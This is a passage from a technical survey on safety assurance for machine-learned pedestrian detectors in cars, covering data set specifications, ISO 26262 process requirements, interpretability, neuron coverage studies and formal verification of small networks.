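The behaviour of a learned component depends on the examples its developers collected, so a flaw in those examples, such as too few wheelchair users, becomes a flaw in the component. The same flaw can also make the test results unreliable, because developers usually take the test images from the same collection.

The early papers often treated four different flaws as one. The table separates them, with examples for the pedestrian detector.

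| Problem | Example | Does more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage: some kinds of input have no example | No image shows a person on crutches | Only by luck |
| Unrepresentative sampling: shares in the data differ from shares on the road | Test drivers record mostly in dry weather | No, a larger sample repeats the bias |
| Rare dangerous cases: the data match the road, where such cases hardly occur | Ten images in a million show a child running out between parked cars | Yes, but very slowly |
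| Drift: the road changes after training | Electric scooters become common | No |

The remedies can conflict. A sample that accurately represents real traffic contains very few running children. If the developers add staged images of them, the detector trains on more examples of the dangerous case, but the data no longer represent real traffic.

### The training set on the left side of the V

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, named inductive learning, in which a system derives a general rule from examples, as one of five areas where self-driving cars are hard to fit into the V model. The training set takes the place of the missing requirements on the left side of the V, and images that the developers held back from training take the place of the tests on the right.

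This substitution works only if the held-back images are independent of the training images. If the same test cars recorded both sets in the same town, both sets may lack the same things, and the detector will pass despite those gaps. Overfitting can stay hidden in the same way. If most pedestrians in the recordings happen to stand near a zebra crossing, the network may learn to look for the stripes, and it will still score well as long as the test images share the coincidence. Koopman and Wagner also point to the "black swan", an event so rare that nothing in the collected examples suggests it.

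They did not expect engineers to certify the learning algorithms themselves any time soon. They thought it more realistic to design the rest of the system so that existing software safety methods apply, for instance by pairing a complex function with a simpler monitor. They also suggested that a company release its cars in phases, starting with restricted driving conditions and relaxing the restrictions step by step, so that the first data set has to cover only a small range of conditions.

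### Why a low average error is not enough

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety mathematically as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An event is harmful only if its cost to people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown because people lack knowledge they could in principle obtain.

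Training deals with risk in a narrow sense. Let *X* be an input, *Y* the correct answer, *f* their joint probability density and *L* the loss function. The risk of a function *h* is

*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)] = ∫∫ *L*(*h*(*x*), *y*) *f*(*x*, *y*) d*y* d*x*

Developers do not know *f*. They have *m* examples, and the training algorithm minimises the average loss over these, the empirical risk:

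*R*<sub>emp</sub>(*h*) = (1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), *y*<sub>i</sub>)

If the examples come from *f*, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as *m* grows. Varshney gives four reasons why this is not enough for safety:

- The examples may come from a different distribution than the inputs in use. If developers cannot find out which distribution, they cannot correct for the difference.
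- Even a correct sample may contain nothing from regions where *f* is small. There the answer depends entirely on inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that developers build in when they choose a type of model.
- A system in use makes a finite number of predictions, and its average loss on these may be much larger than *R*(*h*).
- The loss function measures an abstract error, which may have little to do with the harm to people.

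Suppose a test set has 10,000 images with a pedestrian, and ten of them show a child running out between parked cars. Detector A misses 50 ordinary pedestrians and no children. Detector B misses 40 ordinary pedestrians and all ten children. With a loss of 1 for each miss, both have an empirical risk of 0.005. If the developers set the loss for a missed child at 100, A stays at 0.005 and B rises to 0.104. The higher loss brings the calculation closer to the real harm, but situations absent from the data still add nothing to the empirical risk, whatever loss the developers assign to them.

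The argument about finite numbers is weaker for cars than for the applications Varshney had in mind. His Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, involve few decisions with serious consequences. His Type B applications, such as choosing the top story on a news site, involve very many decisions with trivial consequences. A clinic may use a model on only a handful of patients, so its results can differ greatly from the average over all possible patients. A pedestrian detector's decisions have serious consequences, as in Type A, but a fleet of cars processes images on the scale of Type B, so chance variation largely averages out.

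Gaps in the data matter more for cars. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extend the analysis to systems that combine software with machinery, including self-driving cars. They argue that such systems have too many possible outcomes for training samples to cover even moderately well, and that people could hardly list all the outcomes, let alone quantify how bad each would be.

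One of Varshney's remedies borrows the idea of a safety margin from mechanical engineering. Let θ stand for something unknown about the road, and let *R*\*(θ) be the risk of the best model that developers could choose if they knew θ. They then choose the model *h* with the smallest value of

max<sub>θ</sub> (*R*(*h*, θ) − *R*\*(θ))

For example, θ might be the share of driving that takes place at dusk, which the developers know only to lie between 5 and 30 per cent. They have two detectors to choose from, with these miss rates:

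| | By day | At dusk | Overall, 5% dusk | Overall, 30% dusk | Largest excess over the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 1% | 12% | 1.55% | 4.3% | 1.7 points |
| Detector D | 2% | 4% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 0.55 points |

C does better on a test set with 5 per cent dusk images, but Varshney's criterion selects D. The method protects against a wrong estimate of how common dusk is, but only if the developers already know that dusk matters, because θ cannot represent a condition that nobody has thought of.

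### From a concern to process requirements

Salay and Czarnecki drew on Varshney's analysis when they wrote their new requirements for Part 6. Six of their clauses concern data or the training procedure:

| Clause | What developers must do |
|---|---|
| 6.4.1, amended | Write a data set requirements specification beside the partial specification |
| MLDS1 | Collect a data set for training, validation and testing |
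| MLDS2 | Verify that the data set complies with its specification |
| MLDS3 | Analyse and quantify the uncertainty in the data, from sensor noise as well as from missing knowledge |
| MLTR1 | Analyse how training deals with differences between the training and operating environments, with drift, with safety in the loss function and with overfitting |
| MLVT1 | Specify a procedure for dividing the data into training, validation and test sets |

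The order follows the V model, from description to product to check. Salay and Czarnecki also reuse the methods that Part 6 lists for deriving test cases: requirements analysis, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. They apply these methods to the whole data set, including the training images.

They require the data to be "adequately representative", meaning that it must cover the range of possible inputs sufficiently and represent higher-risk inputs better, so that the detector makes fewer errors on them. This differs from the statistical sense of the term, because rare dangerous cases make up a larger share of the data than they do on the road. If half of the test images show dusk, for example, detector D misses 3 per cent of the pedestrians in the test, although it misses 2.1 per cent on a road with 5 per cent dusk. The developers can recalculate the figure if they know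 how common each condition is on the road. Otherwise, they can use the test to estimate the detector's error rate in each condition but not its overall error rate in use.

Under MLDS3, Salay and Czarnecki divide missing knowledge into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. A known unknown is an example that nobody has collected but that resembles existing ones closely enough for its label to follow from theirs. Developers can generate these, for instance by adding artificial snow to a labelled street scene. For unknown unknowns, Salay and Czarnecki list only possibilities, such as simulating rare events, or running two different autopilots in one car and saving the scenes where they disagree. Developers could also argue that nearly all cases relevant to safety are either known or known unknowns, and add a monitor that detects novel inputs in the car. The argument is the weak step because it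 makes a claim about cases that nobody has identified.

MLVT1 contains no rules for dividing the data, and a careless split can invalidate the test. If developers randomly assign the frames of a video to the training and test sets, nearly identical images of the same person end up in both. The network can then score well by reproducing what it learned about that person.

### Input partitioning and its arithmetic

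Salay and Czarnecki suggest specifying coverage through input partitioning, a technique from black-box testing. Developers choose a characteristic of the input, such as weather, and divide its range into blocks, such as dry, rain, fog and snow, that together cover every possibility. They do the same for other characteristics and then choose samples from different combinations of blocks.

The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Suppose a team uses ten attributes: time of day, weather, road surface, distance, background, and the pedestrian's age, clothing, posture, direction of movement and degree of concealment. With four values each, there are 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. Staging and filming one scene per combination, at one minute each, would take a crew about 17,500 hours, or two years of work day and night. An eleventh attribute with four values would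 raise this to eight years.

Software testers therefore often settle for weaker coverage, in which only some of the values have to occur together:

| What must occur at least once | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Every value of every attribute | 40 |
| Every pair of values from two attributes | 720 |
| Every triple of values from three attributes | 7,680 |
| Every full combination | 1,048,576 |

A single scene contains 45 of the 720 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all. But those scenes may miss a failure that requires four values at once, such as when a detector fails only if a child in dark clothing stands half hidden at dusk. The team can also reduce the number of combinations by restricting the function. If the car drives itself only by day and never in fog or snow, time of day and weather have two values each, and 262,144 combinations remain. Some of these are impossible,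 such as heavy rain on a dry road, but most are not.

Full coverage of the attribute combinations would prove less for a neural network than for programmed software. The technique assumes that inputs in the same block lead to similar behaviour. This is plausible for a program that compares a speed with a threshold, because all speeds on one side of the threshold take the same path through the code. But a neural network may give different answers for two images in the same block, such as two of an adult at dusk in the rain. Coverage also depends on which attributes and values the team chooses. If "posture" has the values standing, walking, running and bending, the data can cover every combination and include no one in a wheelchair.

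### Can a data specification replace a behavioural one?

Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a specification, but their amended clause requires the data set specification and the partial specification together to prevent violations of the safety requirements. The data set specification therefore has to make up for whatever the partial specification leaves open, which for pedestrian detection is almost everything.

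A behavioural specification can be used to show that a particular output is wrong. A data specification cannot replace it for verification, because it states which images the team must collect but does not give the correct output for images outside the collection. Two teams may train networks on data that comply with the same specification and end up with one detector that recognises people under umbrellas and another that does not.

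A data specification is useful as a basis for tests and reviews. An assessor can spot that umbrellas are missing from a list of required conditions much more easily than from a million images. Testers can report the miss rate separately for each condition on the list. Programmers also test only a finite number of inputs, but Part 6 of ISO 26262 combines their tests with inspection of the code, which covers inputs that nobody tried. Without a comparable inspection of the network, a data specification organizes the evidence but does not extend it to new images.

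### Requirements for a pedestrian crossing

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues wrote such requirements for a self-driving car that must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The car travels in the UK by day, in varying weather. A stereo camera above its rear-view mirror supplies 30 images a second to a neural network. To keep the case simple, the researchers assumed that people cross only at the crossing, and that anyone within a metre of it intends to cross.

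"Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings" (2020) derives the requirements for the detector from the requirement for the car. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing. It may miss each one in at most one of five frames, and it must place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The 50-metre distance is meant to allow a comfortable stop from 60 km/h, with the car slowing by 20 km/h each second. At that rate the car stops in three seconds and needs only 25 metres. The other 25 metres leave a reserve of one and a half seconds at full speed, which could cover the time until the brakes respond, but the published justification does not mention it.

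From these figures Gauerhof and colleagues move on to the data, with 14 requirements under four headings:

- **Relevant:** images must show a road from a vehicle's perspective, with crossings and pedestrians of kinds found in the UK. The image format and camera position must match those of the car, since lenses differ in distortion and colour errors.
- **Complete:** images must include a "sufficient range" of environmental conditions, pedestrians, distances, degrees of concealment and effects of system failures.
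- **Accurate:** every pedestrian must have a correct label and a box that contains the whole body and is at most 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension.
- **Balanced:** no relevant class or feature may be under-represented compared with the others.

An assessor can follow the chain from a collision at a crossing down to the content of the images, which restores some of the traceability that learned components otherwise lack. But the requirements become less precise along the chain. Those for the detector contain three distinct numbers, while the 14 data requirements contain only one, for the size of the boxes. All five completeness requirements depend on the word "sufficient", which leaves open the hardest question about coverage, how many images of which conditions are enough. Gauerhof and colleagues used a public set of video clips that had not been recorded to meet these requirements.

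### The SMIRK braking system

Two years later a Swedish group took up the same requirements and tried to remove the vague word. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that machine learning is safe, which calls for 34 documents and other items of evidence.

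The detector's targets include an accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres, a miss rate of at most 7 per cent within 50 metres and at most 0.1 per cent false alarms per image within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues deliberately replaced the word "sufficient" in the data requirements, which state that the images must include *all* types of pedestrian in the domain, all angles from which the camera can see an upright person, speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and distances from 10 to 100 metres. The team checked the document with a formal inspection, in which reviewers worked alone for two weeks and then compared their findings. This showed that inspection, one of the methods in Part 6, can be used for data requirements.

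The domain is tiny. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. Borg and colleagues could therefore run through a full grid:

| Movement | Variations | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the left | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 280 |
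| Crossing from the right | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 distances | 280 |
| Walking towards the car | 4 speeds × 7 positions across the road | 28 |
| Walking away from the car | 4 speeds × 7 positions across the road | 28 |
| Total for each pedestrian figure | | 616 |

The grid uses eight figures and contains 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show cones, cubes and other simple shapes, for which the car must not brake. The images, labels and other data take up about 185 gigabytes. Adding four kinds of weather and four kinds of light would multiply the pedestrian scenarios by 16, to 78,848. Full coverage was possible here because the domain excluded nearly everything that makes coverage difficult. Even so, the grid falls slightly short of its own requirement because its fastest pedestrian runs at 4 metres per second, or 14.4 km/h.

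The word "all" also covers less than it seems to, because Borg and colleagues took the domain's pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue of figures. Images of these figures were therefore bound to be complete, even though the catalogue has no girls or female road workers. The same limit applies to the objects that are meant not to trigger the brakes, and they report that synthetic data particularly reduce the validity of such negative examples.

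Unlike MLVT1, SMIRK has a clear rule that no pedestrian figure appears in more than one data set. The development data contain a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman whose clothes fall between the two styles. The child, the construction worker and a businesswoman appear only in the verification data, which the developers did not use for training or for choosing the model. This makes the final test demanding, because the network cannot succeed by recognising a familiar figure. It also means that the network learned from three adults and never from a child. The three sets together meet the requirement to include all types of pedestrian, but the training data, where a missing type does the most harm, do not.

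### Data after release

A specification written before release handles drift worse than any other problem. Neither the 14 data requirements for the crossing nor the 20 for SMIRK state when developers must renew their images, and a simulated road does not change over time. MLTR1 requires an analysis of drift, and Salay and Czarnecki also describe "data harvesting", in which the team improves the data set with images that the detector classified with low confidence.

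Harvesting finds new kinds of road user only if the detector's confidence falls on images of them. Many classifiers measure confidence by how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes. Varshney points out that in regions without training samples the boundary may depend on inductive bias alone, so the distance is fairly meaningless there. The detector may therefore misclassify a person on an unfamiliar vehicle with high confidence, and harvesting will then miss the image.

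Researchers were still working on data coverage in 2025, after ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, had devoted a clause to data. That year the York group published its work in a reliability engineering journal as *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025). Feifel, in a dissertation defended in December 2025, still starts from the danger that changes in a car's surroundings expose functional insufficiencies in its pedestrian detector. He proposes a new methodology for machine learning engineering and says that safe detection requires a structured argument with verifiable evidence that the network works correctly.

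## Interpretability, software units and structural coverage

An assessor can learn from a data specification what went into the pedestrian detector, but Part 6 of ISO 26262 also requires evidence about the software itself. Its methods assume that reviewers can read the logic, that developers can build and test units separately, and that each test executes only part of the code. A neural network has millions of weights instead of readable logic, its layers do not correspond to parts of the driving task, and it runs the same full sequence of calculations on every image.

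### Reading a trained model

Clause 8.4.5 lists eight methods for verifying the design and code of a unit. Salay and Czarnecki considered what each would require for a trained model:

| Method | What it requires for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Walk-through, inspection | A model that people can interpret, since people do the work |
| Semi-formal verification | A search for inputs that produce a wrong output |
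| Formal verification | A proof that the partial specification follows from the model |
| Control flow and data flow analysis | A comparable structure, such as the branches of a decision tree |
| Static code analysis | Tools that check properties of the model, or methods that explain its answers |
| Semantic code analysis | Translation into an equivalent form for which analysis tools exist |

If a line of code rejects every object taller than 2.4 metres, a reviewer can tell by reading it that the car will ignore a person on stilts. Nobody can read such a rule from the weights of a neural network. A black-box tester can still find the fault with a labelled image of a person on stilts, but only if they think of that case beforehand.

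Salay and Czarnecki add that engineers need some understanding of a model to interpret the results of formal verification or static analysis. They also argue that interpretability would be useful even without a specification. Everyone knows what pedestrians look like, so a reviewer who could see how the detector identifies them would notice bad logic, such as a reliance on the stripes of a zebra crossing, without a document that defines "pedestrian".

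Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, retrieved 950 papers on the subject from six digital libraries and concluded that better interpretability was a crucial need for industry.

### Explanations and justifications

Some models can be interpreted directly. A Bayesian network links variables by probabilities, and in one built for weather forecasts, the nodes can represent temperature or type of precipitation. A small decision tree is also interpretable, but becomes less so as the number of inputs grows or when its features have no intuitive meaning. Researchers mostly try to explain neural networks after training. They may approximate the whole network with a decision tree or a set of rules, or explain one output at a time, for instance with a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced it most.

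These descriptions are not equivalent to the network. A reviewer who inspects an extracted decision tree learns nothing about the inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. A heat map may correctly show that the detector relied on the lower half of a figure without showing whether the legs or the shadow between them mattered.

Salay and Czarnecki distinguish two kinds of verbal explanation. An introspective explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, while a justification is a learned description of how a person might justify the same answer. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian and a second model, trained on human-written sentences, adds "because the figure has a head and two legs". The second model might produce this sentence even if the detector had reacted only to the stripes of the crossing. Salay and Czarnecki accept only introspective explanations as a basis for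 safety assurance. Justifications are easier for lay people to understand, which makes them more likely to mislead an assessor.

An assessor can test such a sentence by changing the image. If the detector still reports a person when the assessor paints over the legs, but not when the assessor removes the stripes, the sentence was a justification. The test shows only that this explanation is wrong, and a new image may need a new test.

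### Choosing models, features and test results

Three of the requirements that Salay and Czarnecki added to Part 6 depend on interpretability. MLMS1 requires developers to choose the type of model that "maximizes interpretability relative to the expressiveness required to correctly implement the function". If they choose a less interpretable model, they must justify the choice in the safety case. MLMS1 takes precedence over MLMS2, the preference for models with the partial specification built in.

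The word "correctly" has to be defined by an acceptable error rate, because no learned detector is correct on every image. Suppose a deformable part model, whose parts people can inspect, misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and a neural network misses 4 per cent. If the safety requirements allow 5 per cent, the developers must use the network, but if they allow 12 per cent, they must use the part model. If the requirements set no limit, the developers can always justify the network by its lower miss rate, and MLMS1 has no effect.

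MLFS1 requires an analysis showing that all features the model uses are causally related to its output. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using LIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output, and having an expert judge whether the important features were relevant. This covers only the outputs that someone examines, although the requirement applies to all features. "Causally related" is also too broad. People cross the road at a zebra crossing because of its stripes, so the stripes are causally related to pedestrians, but a detector that relied on them would miss anyone crossing elsewhere. The requirement would have to be limited to features of the person.

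Under MLTE1, developers must analyse test results to find out why each test passed or failed. Salay and Czarnecki regard a pass for the wrong reason as a form of unintended functionality, and unit tests under clause 9.4.3 must give confidence that such functionality is absent. The two authors mention that a learned component could report its reasoning with each answer. An assessor would then have to establish that the report is introspective, which leads back to the problem of justifications. At one minute per image, a person would also need about 167 hours to examine the explanations for 10,000 test images, and would have to start again after each retraining.

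In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), Cheng, Diehl and colleagues at the German research institute fortiss proposed replacing the usual traceability from requirements to code with traceability from neurons to features. Developers would associate individual neurons with the conditions under which they become active, such as the presence of a wheel in the image. In their case study, existing techniques achieved this only in part.

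### Does an end-to-end network have units?

ISO 26262 defines a software architecture as a hierarchy of components and their interactions. The hierarchy lets assessors understand a complex system piece by piece, and lets engineers combine proofs about single components into a proof about the whole. Salay and colleagues had this in mind in 2017 when they advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network covers the whole path from sensor to control command. Their example was the steering network that Bojarski and colleagues (2016) had trained at the chip company Nvidia. Salay and colleagues argued as follows:

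1. Safety assurance under ISO 26262 relies on a stable hierarchy of components.
2. An end-to-end network contains no component that anyone developed independently of the whole.
3. An analyst may find parts with distinct functions inside the trained network, but these emerged in training, and retraining on slightly different data can change them arbitrarily.

They considered the objection that a network's layers are its architecture, and replied that the layers are closer to a generic platform on which the learned function runs. The same arrangement of layers could learn to steer a car or to classify photographs of birds, so an assessor learns nothing about how the car steers by understanding that arrangement.

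Another objection is that a car on the road runs one fixed network, so an assessor could analyse the released version. This weakens the third premise, but the problem remains because the analysis would lose its value with the next update. In a programmed architecture, by contrast, the division into lane detection and path planning survives when developers retrain one component.

The second premise also applies to networks that Salay and colleagues were willing to accept. The pedestrian detector runs from pixels to boxes without any separately developed parts. They conceded that a learned component can be too complex, and that in the extreme case an architecture may consist of a single component. ISO 26262 guards against this by limiting the size of components and requiring each to have a coherent purpose, but assessors can hardly judge the complexity of a model they cannot interpret. A detector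 and an end-to-end network therefore differ in degree, but the difference still matters to testers. They can compare the detector's boxes with labelled images before any software acts on them, whereas an end-to-end network combines everything it has learned about lanes, obstacles and curves into a single steering value.

Developers could train an end-to-end network to output lanes and obstacles as well as the steering angle, so that testers have something to check. But the network might report an obstacle correctly and not use that result to calculate the steering angle. Like a justification in words, the additional output would show what the network can recognise but not why it steers as it does.

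Salay and colleagues also cited Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who argued that an end-to-end approach in some cases needs exponentially more training examples than a programmed architecture. For example, suppose the correct steering angle depends on four aspects of a scene, each with ten possible values. Four separate components need examples of 40 values in total, while a network that has to learn every combination needs 10,000 examples. A network that learned to separate the four aspects without being programmed to would need far fewer, so the size of the gap depends on what the network learns.

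End-to-end data are also cheaper. In a public data set from the online school Udacity, each frame of driving video comes with the steering wheel angle at that moment, so nobody has to draw boxes around pedestrians. A carmaker may be able to afford many more examples, but rare dangerous scenes will still make up only a small share of them.

Salay and colleagues acknowledged that end-to-end learning had shown some success in automated driving, but that success does not resolve the question of what an assessor can verify. They were less clear about what the standard should do. In their analysis they recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning, whereas in their summary they recommended that it allow machine learning only at the component level. Under the first recommendation, a carmaker could still try to justify an end-to-end network, while under the second it could not claim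 compliance for one.

### From lines of code to neurons

Under clause 9.4.5, testers measure structural coverage, the share of a unit's code that their tests have exercised. If the share is too low, they must add tests or give a rationale. Part 6 lists three measures. Suppose a unit brakes if a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away and the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h:

| Test | Distance | Speed | Result | Coverage reached with this and the tests above |
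|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 50 km/h | Brakes | Statement coverage: every statement has run |
| 2 | 40 m | 50 km/h | Does not brake | Branch coverage: the decision has gone both ways |
| 3 | 20 m | 5 km/h | Does not brake | MC/DC: each condition has changed the decision by itself |

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. When a branch is uncovered, the tester can read which condition leads to it. The tester then writes the missing test or finds that no requirement calls for the branch, in which case coverage has helped reveal unintended functionality.

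The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so almost any image executes all of it. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues showed that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute all the code of the networks they examined.

Cheng and colleagues argued that MC/DC fails in one of two ways, depending on the function that a neuron applies to its sum. If the function is smooth, such as the arctangent, the neuron contains no if-statement and a single test satisfies MC/DC. If it is the common ReLU function, which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, every neuron contains an if-statement. The number of possible combinations then doubles with each neuron, reaching about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 neurons. Cheng and colleagues therefore called MC/DC intractable, but this overstates the difficulty. Each if-statement has only one condition, so MC/DC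 in the strict sense requires only that every neuron be active in one test and inactive in another, not that the tests cover every combination.

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. For a set of tests *T*, a threshold *t* and a network with the set of neurons *N*, it is

*NC*(*T*, *t*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : *f*(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

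where *f*(*n*, *x*) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the counterpart of statement coverage. In the *DeepXplore* comparison, neuron coverage was still below 34 per cent when code coverage had reached 100 per cent.

A network with three neurons shows what the measure can miss. Let *a* be the brightness of a figure and *b* the brightness of the background, both between 0 and 1. The correct answer is "pedestrian" whenever the two differ. The neurons compute

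*n*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *a* − *b*), *n*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *b* − *a*), *n*<sub>3</sub> = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

and the network reports a pedestrian if *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> − 2*n*<sub>3</sub> is greater than 0. The neuron *n*<sub>3</sub> responds to bright scenes, and its weight of −2 is a fault that training has left behind.

| Test | *a* | *b* | *n*<sub>1</sub> | *n*<sub>2</sub> | *n*<sub>3</sub> | Sum | Network's answer | Correct answer |
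|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | None | None |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | None | Pedestrian |

Tests A, B and C all pass and activate all three neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent. Test D exposes the fault, because the network overlooks a bright figure in a bright scene. But D activates no new neuron, so a tool that keeps only tests that raise coverage would discard it.

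Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018) adapted MC/DC to networks. According to *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), their variant builds on the dependence between neurons in adjacent layers. In the small network, the three neurons are the conditions and the network's answer is the decision. To cover *n*<sub>3</sub>, testers need two inputs, such as A and D, between which only *n*<sub>3</sub> switches on or off and the answer changes. Any other pair must also include an input like D, so testers cannot complete this coverage without triggering the fault. The example favours the method because the wrong weight lies on the connection that the pair tests. The method also requires a lot of testing, because two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs of neurons to cover.

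### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Salay and Czarnecki mentioned both measures in 2018 as possible substitutes for the coverage measures of Part 6, before much independent evidence existed. Two papers raised doubts the following year. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes to the way testers had searched for faults. They had looked for adversarial examples, which are plentiful throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide up, so the search probably found the faults and high coverage contributed little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks tested with higher coverage were not reliably more robust.

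Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) report the largest early experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*. They generated adversarial examples for eight networks, including two versions of Nvidia's steering network, using two standard methods. They added a term to both methods that rewards more even activity among the neurons, which raises coverage. This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They checked how coverage at four thresholds related to the share of images that fooled the network.

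Only 2 of the 64 combinations of network, method and threshold showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. On average, 65 per cent of the images fooled the network without the additional term, but only 35 per cent did when the term had its greatest weight. The images also tended to become less natural. In a test that began with equal numbers of each handwritten digit, raising coverage by about 40 per cent turned 45 per cent of the network's answers into the digit 8.

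The result depends heavily on the choice of threshold alone. The unmanipulated test images activated on average 86 per cent of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 1.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. Safety requirements do not determine which figure is right.

Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage artificially, so one could object that a test set with more kinds of real road scene would fare better. They also checked two tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, and found no better relation between coverage and defects. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* reports that many of the driving scenes these tools produced had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) comes closer to answering the objection. It compares selected subsets of test inputs by their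 coverage and the number of faults they reveal, and also finds coverage a poor indicator of faults. For perception in automated driving, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage and its Application to Test Generation* (2020) calls the link between high coverage and safety "elusive".

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier study with four data sets and nine models. Tests generated to raise coverage found fewer defects than tests from adversarial methods. Retraining on inputs that raised coverage improved the models no more than retraining on inputs that left it unchanged. However, retraining on adversarial examples did not repair the defects found by the coverage-driven tests, so those tests were not redundant.

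Some narrower measures have done better. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focused on the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions and reported that their measure was useful. In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests that covered more of certain critical pathways through the network failed more often, with a significant correlation in all the models. The method had selected these pathways to locate faults, so the result supports using them as a guide to where faults may be, whereas Clause 9.4.5 requires a measure of how complete the tests are.

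Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that both sides have often tested the wrong thing. A set of edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, just as one failing test of a program covers less code than a hundred passing ones. Nearly all the studies also treat adversarial examples as the faults to find. For the pedestrian detector, a gap in the training images, such as too few wheelchair users, is a more common danger, and most of this evidence is not relevant to it. Kim and colleagues recommend using real faults, or faults that engineers insert deliberately. In a small trial with 101 networks containing such faults, the ordinary test images exposed 44, and slightly altered versions of those images exposed 46.

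They also examined a measure from 2023 that uses the variance of the neurons' outputs instead of thresholds. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so additional testing can lower coverage. The measure's developers therefore ignored tests that did not raise it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.4 per cent across 20 random orders of the same images. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can hardly judge whether coverage is sufficient, as clause 9.4.5 requires.

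Even a well-behaved measure of neuron coverage would give testers less information than code coverage. Testers can work out from an uncovered branch which kind of scene is missing, but they can't do this from an inactive neuron unless somebody has established what the neuron responds to.

### Proof in place of coverage

Cheng and colleagues made a more radical proposal than Salay and Czarnecki, which was to drop MC/DC for neural networks and use formal analysis against safety properties instead. They tested this on a network that suggests motorway manoeuvres. Its 84 input variables describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles on each side and the road, and it outputs probabilities for sideways speed and acceleration. The safety property was that the network must never suggest a large speed to the left while another vehicle is on that side. They checked that the training data contained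 no such manoeuvre, then translated the network into mathematical constraints and used a program to calculate the worst case.

| Neurons | Largest suggested speed to the left with a vehicle there | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
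| 4 × 60 | No maximum found in time; proof that it never exceeds 3 m/s | 3.1 hours |

These limits hold for every possible input, which no number of tests could establish. All the networks had learned from the same data, which contained no risky examples, yet their worst cases differed by a factor of more than four. Cheng and colleagues were surprised that some of the networks did not guarantee the safety property. The proof covers the mean of the suggested speeds, so the network could still give some probability to a faster move.

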